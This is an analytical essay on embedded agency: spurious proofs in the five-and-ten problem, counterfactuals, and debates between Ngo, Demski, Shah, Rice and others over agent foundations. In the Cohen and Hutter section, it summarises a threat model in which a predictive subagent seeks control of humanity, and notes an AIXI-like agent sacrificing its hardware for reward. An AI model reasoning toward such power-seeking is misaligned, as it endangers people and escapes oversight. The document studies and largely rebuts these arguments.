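By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. For example, a system that could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" could also prove that 0 = 1, so a consistent system can't prove that conditional. This is surprising, because one might expect a system to be able to prove that whatever it proves is true.

Now let P be "if A returns 5, then U returns 5, and if A returns 10, then U returns 0".

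1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A does not return 10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. All of this follows from the two programs' source code, so the agent's own proof system can establish it.
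6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. P is true, but the agent goes wrong by using "if A returns 10, then U returns 0" as a forecast of what it would get for taking the $10. That statement is true only because the agent never takes the $10. Searching longer doesn't help, because it only gives the agent more time to find the proof.

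Readers of Demski and Garrabrant's post on decision theory asked why the same reasoning doesn't also prove the opposite, that the $5 is worthless. Demski answered that the asymmetry comes from the agent's code, which requires a proof before it takes the $5 but takes the $10 by default. If an agent instead acted on the first proof it found in either direction, the order of the search would matter. An agent that tries short proofs first takes the $10 here, because U is easy to predict. But if U is replaced with a convoluted program that returns the same numbers, the genuine proof becomes longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

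The agent could also look for the proof in which an action earns the most money. Demski thought this a fairly good tool for agents that rely on proofs, though it fails in another puzzle, Troll Bridge.

The commenter Ian Televan objected that the agent makes no mistake, since it isn't programmed to maximise money. Demski agreed that it doesn't miscalculate, but complained that a designer who had never heard of spurious proofs could write such an agent by accident. He said that someone had once seriously proposed something like it.

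He also thought it a poor description of how people choose. Someone who knows that they will take the $10 may have an absurd idea of the alternative, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the $5". This does no harm, because they are already taking the better option. The agent, however, has equally absurd ideas about the $10 while it takes the $5. Televan said that when he compares options, he is blind to the fact that he would never choose the worse one. Demski replied that the task was to formalise which facts an agent should ignore so that it reliably chooses well.

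### Uncertainty as a way out

Emmy, the agent in the example, knows her own source code perfectly. A commenter under the full text found this assumption dogmatic, and asked how Emmy could be certain of her code, or even that she was a computer. If she had doubts, she would have a reason to keep looking until she discovered that taking the $10 pays $10. Another forum user thought the whole puzzle about counterfactuals would disappear once theorists made the realistic assumption that agents have incomplete world-models and imperfect self-knowledge.

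The premise is true of people and of any program that runs on hardware that can fail. But Demski and Garrabrant argue that a little uncertainty often doesn't help. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same reasoning within that 95%. Uncertainty does prevent division by zero. The probability of outcome B given action A is P(A and B) divided by P(A), which is undefined if the agent gives A no chance. Any chance above zero produces an answer, but that answer may not be reasonable.

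In their example, an agent is confident that it will take the left path, and it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 5, the right path is worth 10, and damaged circuits reduce the payoff by 100. The agent expects going right to yield 10 − 100 = −90, so it goes left. The right path is better for an undamaged agent, but this agent never learns that because it never goes right while undamaged.

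Another commenter, Abe Dillon, objected that nobody concludes a camera is insane because a cosmic ray turned one pixel of a photograph white. He is right that a freak event need not have further consequences. But the example only requires that the agent links unusual actions with faults, and that link is accurate if faults are the only thing that makes it act unusually.

The commenter Gurkenglas suggested a more careful use of uncertainty. The agent always leaves a chance ε of taking the other bill, where ε is smaller than any ordinary positive number, and it assumes that its payoff is a linear function of the probabilities. If it found a spurious proof that the $10 was worthless, it would expect to get 5 − 5ε by almost always taking the $5, but it would actually get 5 + 5ε. Since the forecast is wrong, it can't be self-fulfilling, and Löb's theorem no longer applies.

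Garrabrant accepted much of this. He thought an agent could follow causal decision theory if it had a true source of randomness that nothing else in the world responded to. But he objected that the proposal implicitly separates the agent from its environment, and he gave two cases where this separation causes problems.

In the first, the agent plays a game of matching pennies, which it wins if both players choose the same side. Its opponent can predict the probability p that the agent will choose heads, but not the choice itself. The opponent picks heads if p is below one half and tails otherwise, so the agent wins with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. It always loses if p is 0 or 1, and wins half the time if p is one half. An agent that assumed its chance of winning changed linearly between p = 0 and p = 1 would expect to lose whatever it did. Gurkenglas answered that each value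 of p should count as a separate action, which gives the right result. Garrabrant replied that the agent still has to discover which description fits its situation, which requires working out how far it controls the opponent's prediction.

In the second case, two copies of the agent each face the five-and-ten problem, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Let p now be the probability of taking the $10. An agent that can prove the copies act alike calculates a payoff of 5 + 5p, which favours the $10. If it can also prove through Löb's theorem that the other copy takes the $5, it calculates 5 − 5p, which favours the $5. These results conflict, so the agent falls back on a default. If the default is $5, both copies take the $5, which makes the conclusion of the spurious proof true. Gurkenglas responded that the other copy randomises too, so neither can prove what the other will do.

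That reply seems to work for the twins example, since a copy of the agent includes a copy of its random device. It works less well for the sequence's example of a would-be security guard, who can't learn the consequences of being known as a thief from rare, random thefts.

A user called Shmi wanted to drop the question. Shmi argued that an agent that made a different choice would be a different agent, so this one should inspect its code, see that it takes the $10, and stop there. Vladimir Nesov replied that the inspection is useful only if it can affect the decision, in which case the agent needs a response ready if it finds that it takes the $5. It could, for instance, take the $10 instead. Under this "chicken rule", as Nesov called it, the agent does the opposite of what it has concluded it will do. Shmi thought that an agent that got the wrong answer about itself just needed a better tool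 for analysing programs, but no tool can give a correct prediction to an agent that is built to contradict it.

### Logic, size, ontology and causes

One reader of the full text asked whether a weaker logic would block the spurious proof. In a relevance logic, a false statement no longer implies everything, because "if p, then q" requires a real connection between p and q. The fourth step of the derivation would then fail, since A not returning 10 has no bearing on whether 10 leads to 0. The agent could presumably still prove that taking the $10 pays $10, which follows from U's code.

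This might well fix the example, provided that the weaker logic is strong enough for the rest of the agent's reasoning. But the problem also arises without proofs, since the agent with the cosmic ray goes wrong by using ordinary conditional probabilities. So Dillon's remark that engineers have largely given up logic-based systems for statistical ones doesn't remove the puzzle.

Another objection concerns Demski and Garrabrant's claim that Emmy is too small to hold a complete model of her world. A commenter pointed out that many fractals contain exact miniature copies of themselves. Someone else replied that this only works for infinite sets. The whole numbers can be matched one-to-one with the even numbers, but a finite set can't be matched one-to-one with only part of itself. Real computers have finite memory. A memory of N bits has 2^N possible states, while a world that consists of that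 memory and one extra switch has 2^(N+1), so the memory cannot have a separate state for every state of the world.

The reply is correct, but the objector is partly right. A very repetitive world could have an exact description that fits into a small part of it, though Emmy can't count on her world being that simple. The agent in the five-and-ten problem also has access to its entire source code.

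A forum user made a related point about a modified AIXI, which uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle to reason about worlds that contain agents like itself. The user argued that this agent is embedded in one important sense, but that the sequence seems to exclude it by describing embedded agents as smaller than their worlds. This shows that being inside the world is different from having limited resources. Some of Emmy's problems come from being inside the world and would remain if she had unlimited computing power, while others come from her limited resources.

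Readers also questioned whether *ontological crises* belonged on the list. An agent has such a crisis when it discovers that its model or its goal uses concepts that don't match the real world. For example, a machine built to store caloric, the fluid that chemists once thought heat was, might learn that no such fluid exists. A commenter thought a Cartesian agent could face this just as easily, which seems right, since nothing in the example depends on whether the machine is part of its environment. The best defence of keeping ontological crises on the list is that Emmy will have them more often. Her models are always simplifications, so she will keep replacing them, whereas an agent like Alexei could hold the true model from the start. He would still have a crisis if someone had written his goal in terms that don't match the world.

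Finally, a commenter was surprised that the sequence did not treat Emmy as an agent with a causal model of the world, or cite Judea Pearl's work on causality. Pearl, a computer scientist, represents a system as a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from its causes. To find out what would happen if a variable had a different value, one replaces its rule with that value and lets the other rules run. This method handles the five-and-ten problem easily, because U returns 10 when one sets A to 10 and leaves U's rule alone.

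The method needs a model in which the agent's action is already a separate variable. Demski made a similar point to Televan about a simpler fix, saying that an agent that can draw a boundary between itself and its environment has already solved the problem. The boundary is harder to draw for Emmy and her twin, the second robot with the same code. Emmy could set only her own action by hand, or she could change the output of the code that both robots run. She can use Pearl's rules to work out what follows from each change, but she has to decide which change represents her choice.

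The second option also takes Emmy beyond ordinary causal questions. What a given program returns is a mathematical fact, so she has to imagine that fact being different. One reader could easily imagine that the Sun had gone out, but was not even sure what it would mean for 2 + 2 to equal 3.

### Cohen and Hutter on inputs and outputs

Commenting on Demski and Garrabrant's post on decision theory, Dillon objected mainly that something without a definite way to affect the world isn't an agent. He wrote that a processor has a certain number of pins and a person has a certain number of motor neurons. The commenter dxu replied that physics contains no inputs or outputs, only matter and energy that people find it useful to describe that way.

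The description leaves out that a computer gives off heat, from which another system might infer what it is calculating, and that somebody could read its memory or break it. AIXI can't represent these possibilities, so dxu expected a physical version to sacrifice its own hardware for even a tiny gain in reward. Dillon pointed out that engineers use the ideal gas law every day, although no real gas obeys it. dxu agreed that abstractions are useful but said this one fails when the agent can't be cleanly separated from its environment.

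Hutter, who devised AIXI, and Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, have since defended the use of inputs and outputs. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced AI system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction. Their claim about world-models appears in the preprint, in their reply to what they call the Attention Director Argument, which they trace to Yudkowsky.

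That argument starts from the idea that to predict a person well, a system must sometimes decide what to think about. Some part of the system therefore becomes a *subagent*, with the goal of making accurate predictions. Controlling humanity makes most goals easier to reach, so the subagent tries to take control. Cohen and Hutter answer that the subagent would first have to believe that its choices could affect the outside world. Everything it has experienced fits a simpler model, in which its choices affect only the calculation in progress, so it has no reason to prefer a more complicated one.

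Cohen and Hutter then consider the objection that the subagent's world-model should already cover the effects of its actions, because predicting people requires a good model of the Earth, and the Earth includes the computer on which the subagent runs. They reply that the Earth contains only the actions the subagent actually takes, but to compare its options, the subagent also needs to know about actions it will not take. For each action it considers, it would have to alter its model of the Earth by setting the state of one particular computer to match, and no law of physics fixes the rule for doing this. They conclude that "world-models can and must have inputs and outputs". They think acting at all requires this, and that a better understanding of embeddedness could not remove the requirement.

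*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives independent support to part of their case. It argues that a sufficiently general agent must learn a world model, at least implicitly, and that this model must be more accurate the closer the agent comes to optimal performance and the more complex the goals it can handle. It therefore seems unlikely that a capable agent could do without predicting the results of its actions.

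Cohen and Hutter's argument is hard to fault as a claim about what a decision requires. An agent that compares two actions has to give each a value, and a rule that gives each action a value is a function of actions, whether or not anybody writes it down. This is a good reason to give up any hope that a theory of embedded agents would do without such functions. Demski came close to expressing that hope when he told Televan that the point was to do decision theory without a boundary between agent and environment.

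But Demski and Garrabrant start from the same observation, that the world does not supply a function that takes Emmy's choices as input, and ask where she would get one. Cohen and Hutter consider the difference between worlds and world-models "unproblematic" and point to the many successful world-models. For a chess program, however, a designer outside the game has decided what counts as a move. Demski and Garrabrant note that the five-and-ten problem also looks easy from outside, because dividing the universe into an agent and everything else is "most of the work", and whoever states the problem has already done it.

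The spurious proof itself provides a function of actions, which assigns 5 to taking the $5 and 0 to taking the $10. The table below compares this function with others that an agent might use. For the two robots, suppose that each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

| Problem | How the agent imagines a different action | Value of each action | Choice |
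|---|---|---|---|
| Five-and-ten | It relies on the spurious proof | $5: 5; $10: 0 | $5 |
| Five-and-ten | It sets its action by hand and runs U | $5: 5; $10: 10 | $10 |
| Two robots | It holds the other robot's action fixed | Cooperate: 3 or 0; defect: 4 or 1 | Defect |
| Two robots | It changes both robots' actions together | Cooperate: 3; defect: 1 | Cooperate |

All four functions take actions as inputs and return values, so all four meet Cohen and Hutter's requirement. Everyone agrees which function is correct in the five-and-ten problem, while decision theorists still disagree about the two robots, but the requirement doesn't determine the correct function in either case.

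Cohen and Hutter also allow for a second kind of world-model, which predicts the agent's actions along with its observations. The agent then calculates what to expect, given that it takes a certain action. But this calculation gives 0/0 for an action the agent never takes, and it keeps the agent in the cosmic ray example on the worse path.

Cohen and Hutter's own safety argument depends on the subagent having an incomplete world-model. The subagent's calculations run on a physical computer, and Cohen and Hutter accept that an unusual calculation might affect the outside world by making the hardware malfunction. They expect the subagent never to learn this, because its simple model already fits everything it has seen. That ignorance is useful here, but it shows that a model can have clear inputs and outputs, match all of an agent's experience and still miss some of what the agent could do,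 as dxu feared with AIXI.

A reader proposed one way to choose the right function in *a rephrasing of and footnote to an embedded agency proposal*. Imagine a professor who wonders whether to slash his own car's tyres. He is sensible, so if he did it, he would surely have an excellent reason, such as his car being in a river and his needing the air in the tyres to breathe. It would be silly for him to conclude from this that slashing them is a good idea. He asks instead what would happen to someone just like him who had already committed to slashing them, whatever the reason. Similarly, an agent could evaluate copies of itself, each with one action fixed in advance. These copies don't choose by searching for proofs, so the spurious proof never arises.

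The author finds that this works for the five-and-ten problem but can fail when other agents read the source code. Suppose the agent's partner cooperates only if doing so persuades the other side to cooperate. The copies with fixed actions can't be persuaded, so the partner defects against all of them. The agent then expects its partner to defect whatever the agent does, so it defects too, although the partner might have cooperated with the agent itself. To avoid this, the author adds the assumption that agents who read each other's code do not distinguish between a fixed commitment and a live decision. The author admits that the assumption is restrictive and that a powerful predictor might not satisfy it.

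## The objection that the theory is too abstract to guide machine learning

Someone can accept that Emmy's puzzles are real and still doubt that solving them would help people who train neural networks. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, gave this doubt its best-known form in September 2018, a month before the sequence began. His essay "Realism about rationality" asks whether anyone should expect a simple and powerful theory of intelligence. It doesn't discuss embedded agents, but Ngo wrote that his scepticism about agent foundations was closely tied to his answer.

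### Momentum and fitness

Ngo compared two properties scientists use to describe the world. One is momentum, which is mass times velocity. If a 1,000-kilogram car moving at 20 metres per second hits a stationary car of the same mass and the two lock together, we can calculate that the wreck moves off at 10 metres per second without knowing anything else about the cars.

The other property is evolutionary fitness, which is roughly an organism's success at leaving descendants. Biology makes little sense without it, but no biologist can look at an animal and write down a short equation for its fitness. White fur helps a hare on snow and harms it on bare ground, so the hare's fitness depends on its whole body and everything around it. Ngo didn't expect later biologists to find such an equation, because he saw good reasons to believe that no simple one exists.

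Realists about rationality, in Ngo's sense, expect intelligence to be more like momentum. He listed several ideas that seem natural to them, such as that there is an ideal decision theory, and that contradictory preferences are bad even if they never lead to a bad result. Ngo didn't claim that all these ideas were false. He was generally optimistic about describing things with mathematics, but less so about thought, because human minds, animal minds and neural networks are all messy. He didn't count AIXI as the simple theory that realists hope for, since it works by brute force, just as he wouldn't call physics a simple yet powerful description of biology.

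He also asked how far a rough model can be extended. People predict each other quite well by assuming that others have consistent beliefs and goals. Using that assumption to predict a much smarter agent might be like using Newton's physics in place of Einstein's, which works except in extreme cases. Or it might be like cavemen using their everyday intuitions about motion to reason about outer space.

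Ngo said he was explaining his position, not justifying it, and he mentioned some evidence for the other side, namely that human intelligence copes with many tasks evolution never prepared it for. This suggests that human intelligence has some general principle behind it, but he answered that an animal can also do well in a new environment even if its fitness is hard to formalise.

Vanessa Kosoy, who was developing her own mathematical approach to alignment, thought the comparison was mistaken because fitness has a fairly precise definition, the expected number of descendants, and biologists study evolution with mathematical models. Ngo replied that one could also define intelligence as expected performance on a wide range of tasks. Researchers could use that definition to measure intelligence, but he wanted a model of how it works.

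Kosoy also argued that a general theory can be much simpler than any one of the things it covers. A fairly simple theory of planets might explain which shapes of continent are likely, even though nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. She thought human brains, like that coastline, were full of accidental details, which a theory of all possible minds could leave out.

Another commenter doubted this, because algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps, a more complicated method takes about n^2.8, and a much more complicated one takes about n^2.4. For tables with 1,000 rows, these formulas give a billion steps, about 250 million and about 16 million. The best algorithms for intelligence could be just as intricate. Kosoy answered that computer scientists still understand the problem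 in the way that matters to her, because they can say how the number of steps grows with the size of the table.

Ngo accepted that an abstract theory might exist, but doubted that it would be very useful. A theory of evolution can predict that species which reproduce sexually will adapt faster to new environments. A similar theory of intelligence might predict that agents with more computing power will do better in new environments. He wrote that "what we want is to build better birds", and that such general conclusions don't help much with that or with safety.

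Kosoy's best reply was about cryptography. She suggested that someone in the 1960s could have said codes were too messy for theory to help much in designing them. Cryptographers can now show that many different systems are secure as long as a few mathematical conjectures hold, such as that nobody can quickly find the prime factors of a very large number. These conjectures remain unproved, but there is a lot of evidence for some of them, and engineers can be far more confident in a system's security than if they had to judge each system separately.

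Cryptography is a better precedent for agent foundations than momentum is, because engineers learn something useful from the theory about the particular systems they build. But cryptographers choose designs that fit their proofs, whereas developers get a neural network by training it, and nothing about the training ensures that the result will fit a theory of agents.

### Demski's reply and Ngo's second version

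The discussion turned to embedded agency in 2020, when Demski wrote a review calling Ngo's essay a straw man. He thought that rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but that the case for MIRI's research didn't depend much on which comparison was right. He argued that biologists who had never heard of evolution should want to invent it, because it would explain why different animals have so much in common. He thought MIRI's critics sounded like people telling those biologists that they didn't need to know about evolution.

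Ngo thought the review was helpful and restated his objection, now distinguishing between knowing how something functions and knowing what it is. Someone can work out that 10 volts across 5 ohms produces a current of 2 amps without knowing that a current is a flow of electrons. Knowing about electrons lets them extend the theory to cases that would otherwise be puzzling, so a full understanding eventually needs both kinds of knowledge. Ngo had assumed that MIRI was studying how intelligence functions, and the review persuaded him that it was trying to find out what intelligence is.

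Ngo still doubted the method. He thought MIRI mostly studied what happens as intelligence approaches perfection. Einstein had made progress in physics by imagining extreme speeds, but Ngo wasn't sure that anyone could have discovered evolution by imagining animals that lived for an arbitrarily long time or had arbitrarily many children. He mentioned Thomas Malthus's work on long-term population growth as a possible counterexample. But he thought that "perfect fitness" made no sense even to people who know the theory of evolution, and he suspected the same of perfect rationality. He concluded that the best way to understand intelligence would be to study how it functions.

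Demski partly agreed, and said that his recent work had been moving away from perfect rationality. But he strongly disagreed with Ngo's inclusion of *logical induction* among the theories of perfect agents. Logical induction is a method that Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Only a reasoner with limited computing power needs such a method. It might start with a 10% probability that the millionth digit of pi is a 7 and become more accurate as it calculates, while an ideal Bayesian reasoner is already certain of the answer.

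He said much the same about the sequence, since being embedded largely means having limits. In his view, agent foundations had inherited the idea of perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and was trying to fit that idea into the physical world. He admitted that logical induction still needs massive computing power, because researchers start with an ideal and try "to drag it down to Earth".

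Ngo doubted that adapting an ideal to practical limits would get far if the ideal made no sense. If AIXI isn't useful to study, he wrote, then a version of it with limits on time and program length probably isn't either, though he said he knew very little about that version. Demski also disliked the limited version, and compared it to forcing "an uncomputable peg into a computable hole". But he thought the ideal had already proved useful, because people who multiply the value of each outcome by its probability often make better decisions, even though they never do it perfectly.

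Demski was right that the sequence isn't about unlimited agents, since many of Emmy's problems come from being smaller than her world. His reply is less convincing on method, because researchers can study limited agents and still start from the wrong ideal. Demski was disappointed with his answer and said he hadn't properly addressed Ngo's distinction between how a thing functions and what it is.

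### Shah's three claims

In AI Impacts' interview *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, named realism about rationality as one of his disagreements with MIRI. He described it as the belief that there is an ideal form of intelligence which someone could find and turn into code. His own view was much closer to that of the economist Robin Hanson, who thought of intelligence as a collection of rules of thumb for different tasks. Shah had never resolved this disagreement with anyone, and predicted that more conversations wouldn't help much.

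He tried again anyway, in a long exchange with Demski under Ngo's essay. Shah thought that MIRI was unusually confident of three claims:

1. Researchers can learn more than they already know about how ideal agents reason.
2. What they learn will allow them to build AI systems that they understand better than today's.
3. They will do this in time to affect real AI systems.

Shah agreed that there was more to learn, and partly agreed that learning it would lead to AI systems that people understand better. He didn't believe that this would happen in time, because that would require the problem to be unusually easy or advanced AI to be a long way off. The best argument he could find for MIRI's confidence was realism about rationality, since a simple theory of intelligence might lead quickly to better designs.

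Shah also considered that MIRI might think the current way of building AI was so sure to end badly that even an unlikely plan was worth trying. Demski said this was the closest to his own view. If so, he could defend the research without being confident that it would finish in time, since someone who gives agent foundations a 5% chance of success should still prefer it to an alternative with a 1% chance. But Shah had told AI Impacts that, as an extremely rough guess, there was a 90% chance that advanced AI wouldn't cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who worry about the long-term future. So even if they agreed completely about the theory, they could still disagree about whether to work on it.

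MIRI later shared Shah's doubt about timing. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), MIRI moved away from agent foundations because it had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results soon enough. That supports Shah's conclusion but not necessarily his specific argument for it, since research can run out of time for many reasons.

### Why Shah wanted a precise theory

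Shah's reason has to do with how people build complicated things in layers. Whoever works on one layer tries to ignore the details of the layers below. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can rely on getting the sum of the two numbers. In C, the same expression can go wrong if the sum is too large for the memory set aside for it, so the programmer has to keep the lower layer in mind. Programmers call a layer that doesn't fully hide the details below it a *leaky abstraction*.

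One leak is manageable, but anyone who builds on a leaky layer has to remember its exceptions, and the next person has to remember those and any new ones. Logic gates, the tiny switches inside a computer chip, leak so little that engineers have built search engines many layers above them. Nobody could explain how a search engine works in terms of logic gates alone.

Shah argued that people can build one layer on an imprecise theory, but hardly ever a second on top of the first. For instance, the theory of evolution explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective, but this follows directly from the theory because it is about how bacteria evolve. He couldn't think of anything comparable to a rocket that people had built using their knowledge of evolutionary fitness.

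He expected any theory from MIRI's research to be imprecise, and thought that too many layers would have to be built on it. As he understood the plan, the theory would change how researchers do machine learning, and this new approach would then produce a safe and very capable AI system. He conceded that these steps weren't exactly layers of abstraction, but thought that the same problem would arise. If MIRI instead hoped to build advanced AI without machine learning, he would ask when its theory would account for the amount of computation required.

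Shah therefore partly accepted Demski's caricature. Biologists don't need to know about evolution, he wrote, in the sense that studying it isn't the best use of their time. Someone who wants a better antidepressant, for example, will probably learn more from studying antidepressants than natural selection. Likewise, someone who wants to make trained networks safe should study those networks.

Shah knew that much conceptual work on the safety of machine learning was also imprecise. He defended that work because it is directly about machine learning systems and so needs to support only one layer built on top of it.

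The example of antibiotics also led him to concede that an imprecise theory can help when people have to get something right the first time. He thought doctors would eventually have learned the danger of overuse without the theory of evolution, but more slowly and after more deaths. He accepted that his own preferred approach would look worse if AI abilities were going to jump suddenly, because researchers couldn't gather as much evidence beforehand. Even then, he wouldn't have been convinced that MIRI's approach was the right one.

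### Can a theory support more layers?

Demski thought biologists had built on the concept of fitness. His example was kin selection, the theory of why animals help their relatives. In its simplest form, it predicts that a tendency to help will spread if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely the two are related, is greater than the loss to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the benefit has to be more than twice the loss.

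Demski also thought that evolution has few practical uses mainly because it is slow. People would need to know a lot more about it if they were sending ships to seed other planets with life over geological time. Astronomy is very precise but has few industrial uses, so precision alone doesn't make a theory useful. For him, the question was whether a theory of rationality is the kind that applies to building intelligent machines.

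Daniel Filan, a researcher who had once been an intern at MIRI, pointed to the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait. If offspring are just like their parents, the equation is:

change in average = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of offspring and w̄ is the average number of offspring. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures how much w and z rise and fall together. Suppose half the beetles in a population are 10 millimetres long and have three offspring each, while the other half are 6 millimetres long and have one each. The average length is 8 millimetres, and the covariance and the average number of offspring are both 2, so the equation predicts that the average length will rise by 1 millimetre. Counting the offspring gives the same answer, because three in every four are 10 millimetres long and their average length is 9 millimetres.

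So a theory can be exact even if nobody can calculate fitness from an animal's body, as long as somebody measures it first, for instance by counting offspring. Shah agreed that a complicated input was no problem if people could estimate it well. But the input might be much harder to get for an AI system. Even if a theory predicted exactly what an agent would do given its goals, developers would still have to discover a trained network's goals, which may be the hardest part.

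Demski also questioned whether safety requires exact predictions. He said that people in computer security usually look for an argument with few assumptions, each very likely to be true, rather than rely on an exact model of the attacker. For example, a 128-bit encryption key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values. If trying keys is the fastest way to read a message, it doesn't matter which ones a thief tries first. Demski wanted an argument of this kind for AI.

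Shah replied that the assumptions would have to be about the system people actually build. Such assumptions would be hard even to state, and nearly impossible to be very confident in, if the theory was imprecise and at least one layer removed from that system. This seems right to me for a network that nobody designed around the theory. The reply is weaker if the theory changes how developers build the system, because they could then choose a design for which the assumptions are easier to check.

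Filan thought Shah was too pessimistic about imprecise theories. People use rough theories of management to run companies, and the founders of the United States used a rough theory of liberty to design a government. Shah answered that these results were only one layer above the theories. Filan then agreed that extra layers are dangerous, since each one adds requirements that can fail. If a design has five layers that each work 90% of the time and fail independently, all five will work together only about 59% of the time (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59).

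But Filan added that engineers can plan for failures if the theory comes with error bars, or rough estimates of how wrong it might be. A computer can keep running when some of its transistors fail, because the layers above allow for a certain number of failures. In the same example, suppose that each layer has three independent copies and works as long as at least two of them do. Each layer now works 97.2% of the time, and all five work together about 87% of the time. This improvement depends heavily on the copies being independent, because they will all fail together if they rely on the same false assumption about agents.

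Shah didn't expect a theory of embedded agents to have error bars narrow enough to be useful. He pointed out that theories of how well deep learning generalises to new data lacked such narrow error bars too, except in special cases that didn't cover deep learning's main successes. Filan was more optimistic about the mathematics, but he too saw a problem with machine learning, because he thought deep learning had too little theory of its own. Most of the layers between an abstract theory and a working program, such as the chips and the computer arithmetic, seemed unproblematic to him.

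David Manheim, another researcher, later explained why error bars matter. In his view, a precise theory can lose accuracy as people add layers to it, but they can calculate how much. He gave the example of economists, who know that people aren't fully rational but can begin to estimate how wrong the rational model is. They can't yet do that for the more realistic models from psychology, which makes those models harder to use for a whole economy. By this standard, a theory of agents could be wrong in many ways and still be useful to developers, provided that they could estimate how wrong it was.

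### Rice's map of the disagreement

Filan eventually decided that he, Shah and Demski had argued for so long partly because they meant different things by "realism about rationality". Shah had thought that someone who rejected it would expect a theory of rationality to be about as vague as the theory of liberalism, while Demski had thought such a person would expect something like population genetics, which is full of equations. Filan leaned towards Shah's reading, but also thought of realism as more of a mood than a claim.

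In June 2020, Issa Rice tried to find out what the two sides really disagreed about. Posting as riceissa (2020), in *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, Rice separated several arguments that people had run together. HRAD stands for "highly reliable agent designs", an older name for much of agent foundations. The post later became a paper with Manheim, and Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, distinguished four cases for the research:

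| Case for the research | What it has to produce | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some knowledge that is useful for safety | It might also speed up AI capabilities |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, with or without a precise theory | An imprecise theory can't support enough layers; other research also makes concepts clearer |
| Precise specification | A theory precise enough to build an agent that people understand | There may be no such theory, or it may be impractical to use |
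| Prediction | A theory that roughly predicts what any agent will do | The same objections, to a more demanding goal |

The difference between precise specification and prediction is especially important for machine learning. An engineer who can design one bridge that will stand doesn't necessarily know whether a crudely built bridge made by someone else will hold a lorry. Rice and Manheim describe this as the difference between "there exists" and "for all". Precise specification requires only that people can build one advanced AI system they understand, by whatever method suits the theory, while prediction has to work for every system, including neural networks whose reasoning nobody can follow.

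Rice and Manheim found several people at MIRI who had argued for deconfusion but none who had promised prediction, although some critics seemed to think people at MIRI had promised it. In a comment on riceissa's post, Bensinger wrote that deconfusion and precise specification sounded about right. He didn't expect anyone to have a theory that predicts arbitrary agents while advanced AI is still a new technology. Kosoy also thought such a theory was too ambitious a goal, because analysing arbitrary programs is almost always intractable. John Wentworth, who defended this kind of research, was working towards such a theory and expected to succeed.

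Rice also rebuilt Shah's argument in a set of notes, *Something like realism about rationality*. It has three premises:

1. It is very hard to use an imprecise theory to build something two or more layers above it.
2. Advanced AI systems are two or more layers above theories of embedded rationality.
3. Theories of embedded rationality will always be imprecise.

The notes suggest that MIRI's defenders would reject different premises. Demski would probably deny that the theories must always be imprecise. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would more likely say that even an imprecise theory could help enough. Refuting one of these answers would not refute the other.

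Rice suspected that the argument also needed the premise that even a precise theory is hard to apply to AI systems that weren't built using it. I think this is the strongest version of the objection, because it would hold even if Ngo and Shah were wrong about how precise the theory could be. Rice understood Demski to answer that learning to build agents from the ground up would also help researchers predict trained systems, though only roughly. Demski accepted that nobody can be sure exactly what a learning system will learn when the problem is complex. Rough predictions could be valuable, but Shah thought that predictions like these couldn't support another layer.

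The comments on riceissa's post also show that Shah didn't object to abstract mathematics as such. Kosoy described three plans there. Her first choice was a practical algorithm with a mathematical definition of alignment and either a proof or, as in cryptography, solid evidence that the algorithm meets it. Her second was a practical algorithm modelled on an impractical one that researchers have proved to be aligned. She compared this to deep Q-learning, which adapts an older learning method with known guarantees to neural networks, where the guarantees no longer apply. Her last resort was enough theory to describe every way a system could fail and to argue less formally that a particular algorithm avoids them all.

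Shah was more optimistic about these plans than about MIRI's research because they all directly concern the AI system that people would eventually build. Kosoy replied that her own programme was linked to embedded agency, since human values probably belong to embedded agents and an AI system would need counterfactuals to use what its user knows. So the problems Emmy faces could still fit into a more direct plan, if researchers worked on them with a particular kind of algorithm in mind.

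Ngo also commented there that he was very excited about making concepts clearer, and even about an imprecise theory of intelligence, but wanted researchers to rely more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic. He admitted that some of his earlier criticisms were of things MIRI's researchers didn't consider essential.

### Ngo changes his mind

Ngo later commented under his essay that he had changed his position dramatically and now endorsed something "very close to what I was calling 'rationality realism'". When somebody asked why, he linked to a piece on the difference between alignment and capabilities research. Ngo says he began to rethink that subject in 2024, so his reply dates from that year or later.

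Ngo gave only a short explanation. He thought people should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics. He also agreed with another commenter that there is a rich field of research on thinking, including Turing on computation, Pascal on probability, Darwin on evolution and Hegel on development, though he preferred to call it the study of intelligent agency and wanted to add game theory. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he writes that the principles of agency are "scale-free", meaning that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment, and the other way round.

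Critics of agent foundations can no longer cite the 2018 essay as Ngo's current opinion. His change of mind also carries some weight, because it suggests that a sceptic who understood the objections as well as anyone can come to find realism convincing. But he gave few arguments that others could check, and his change of mind does not affect the strength of the essay's arguments.

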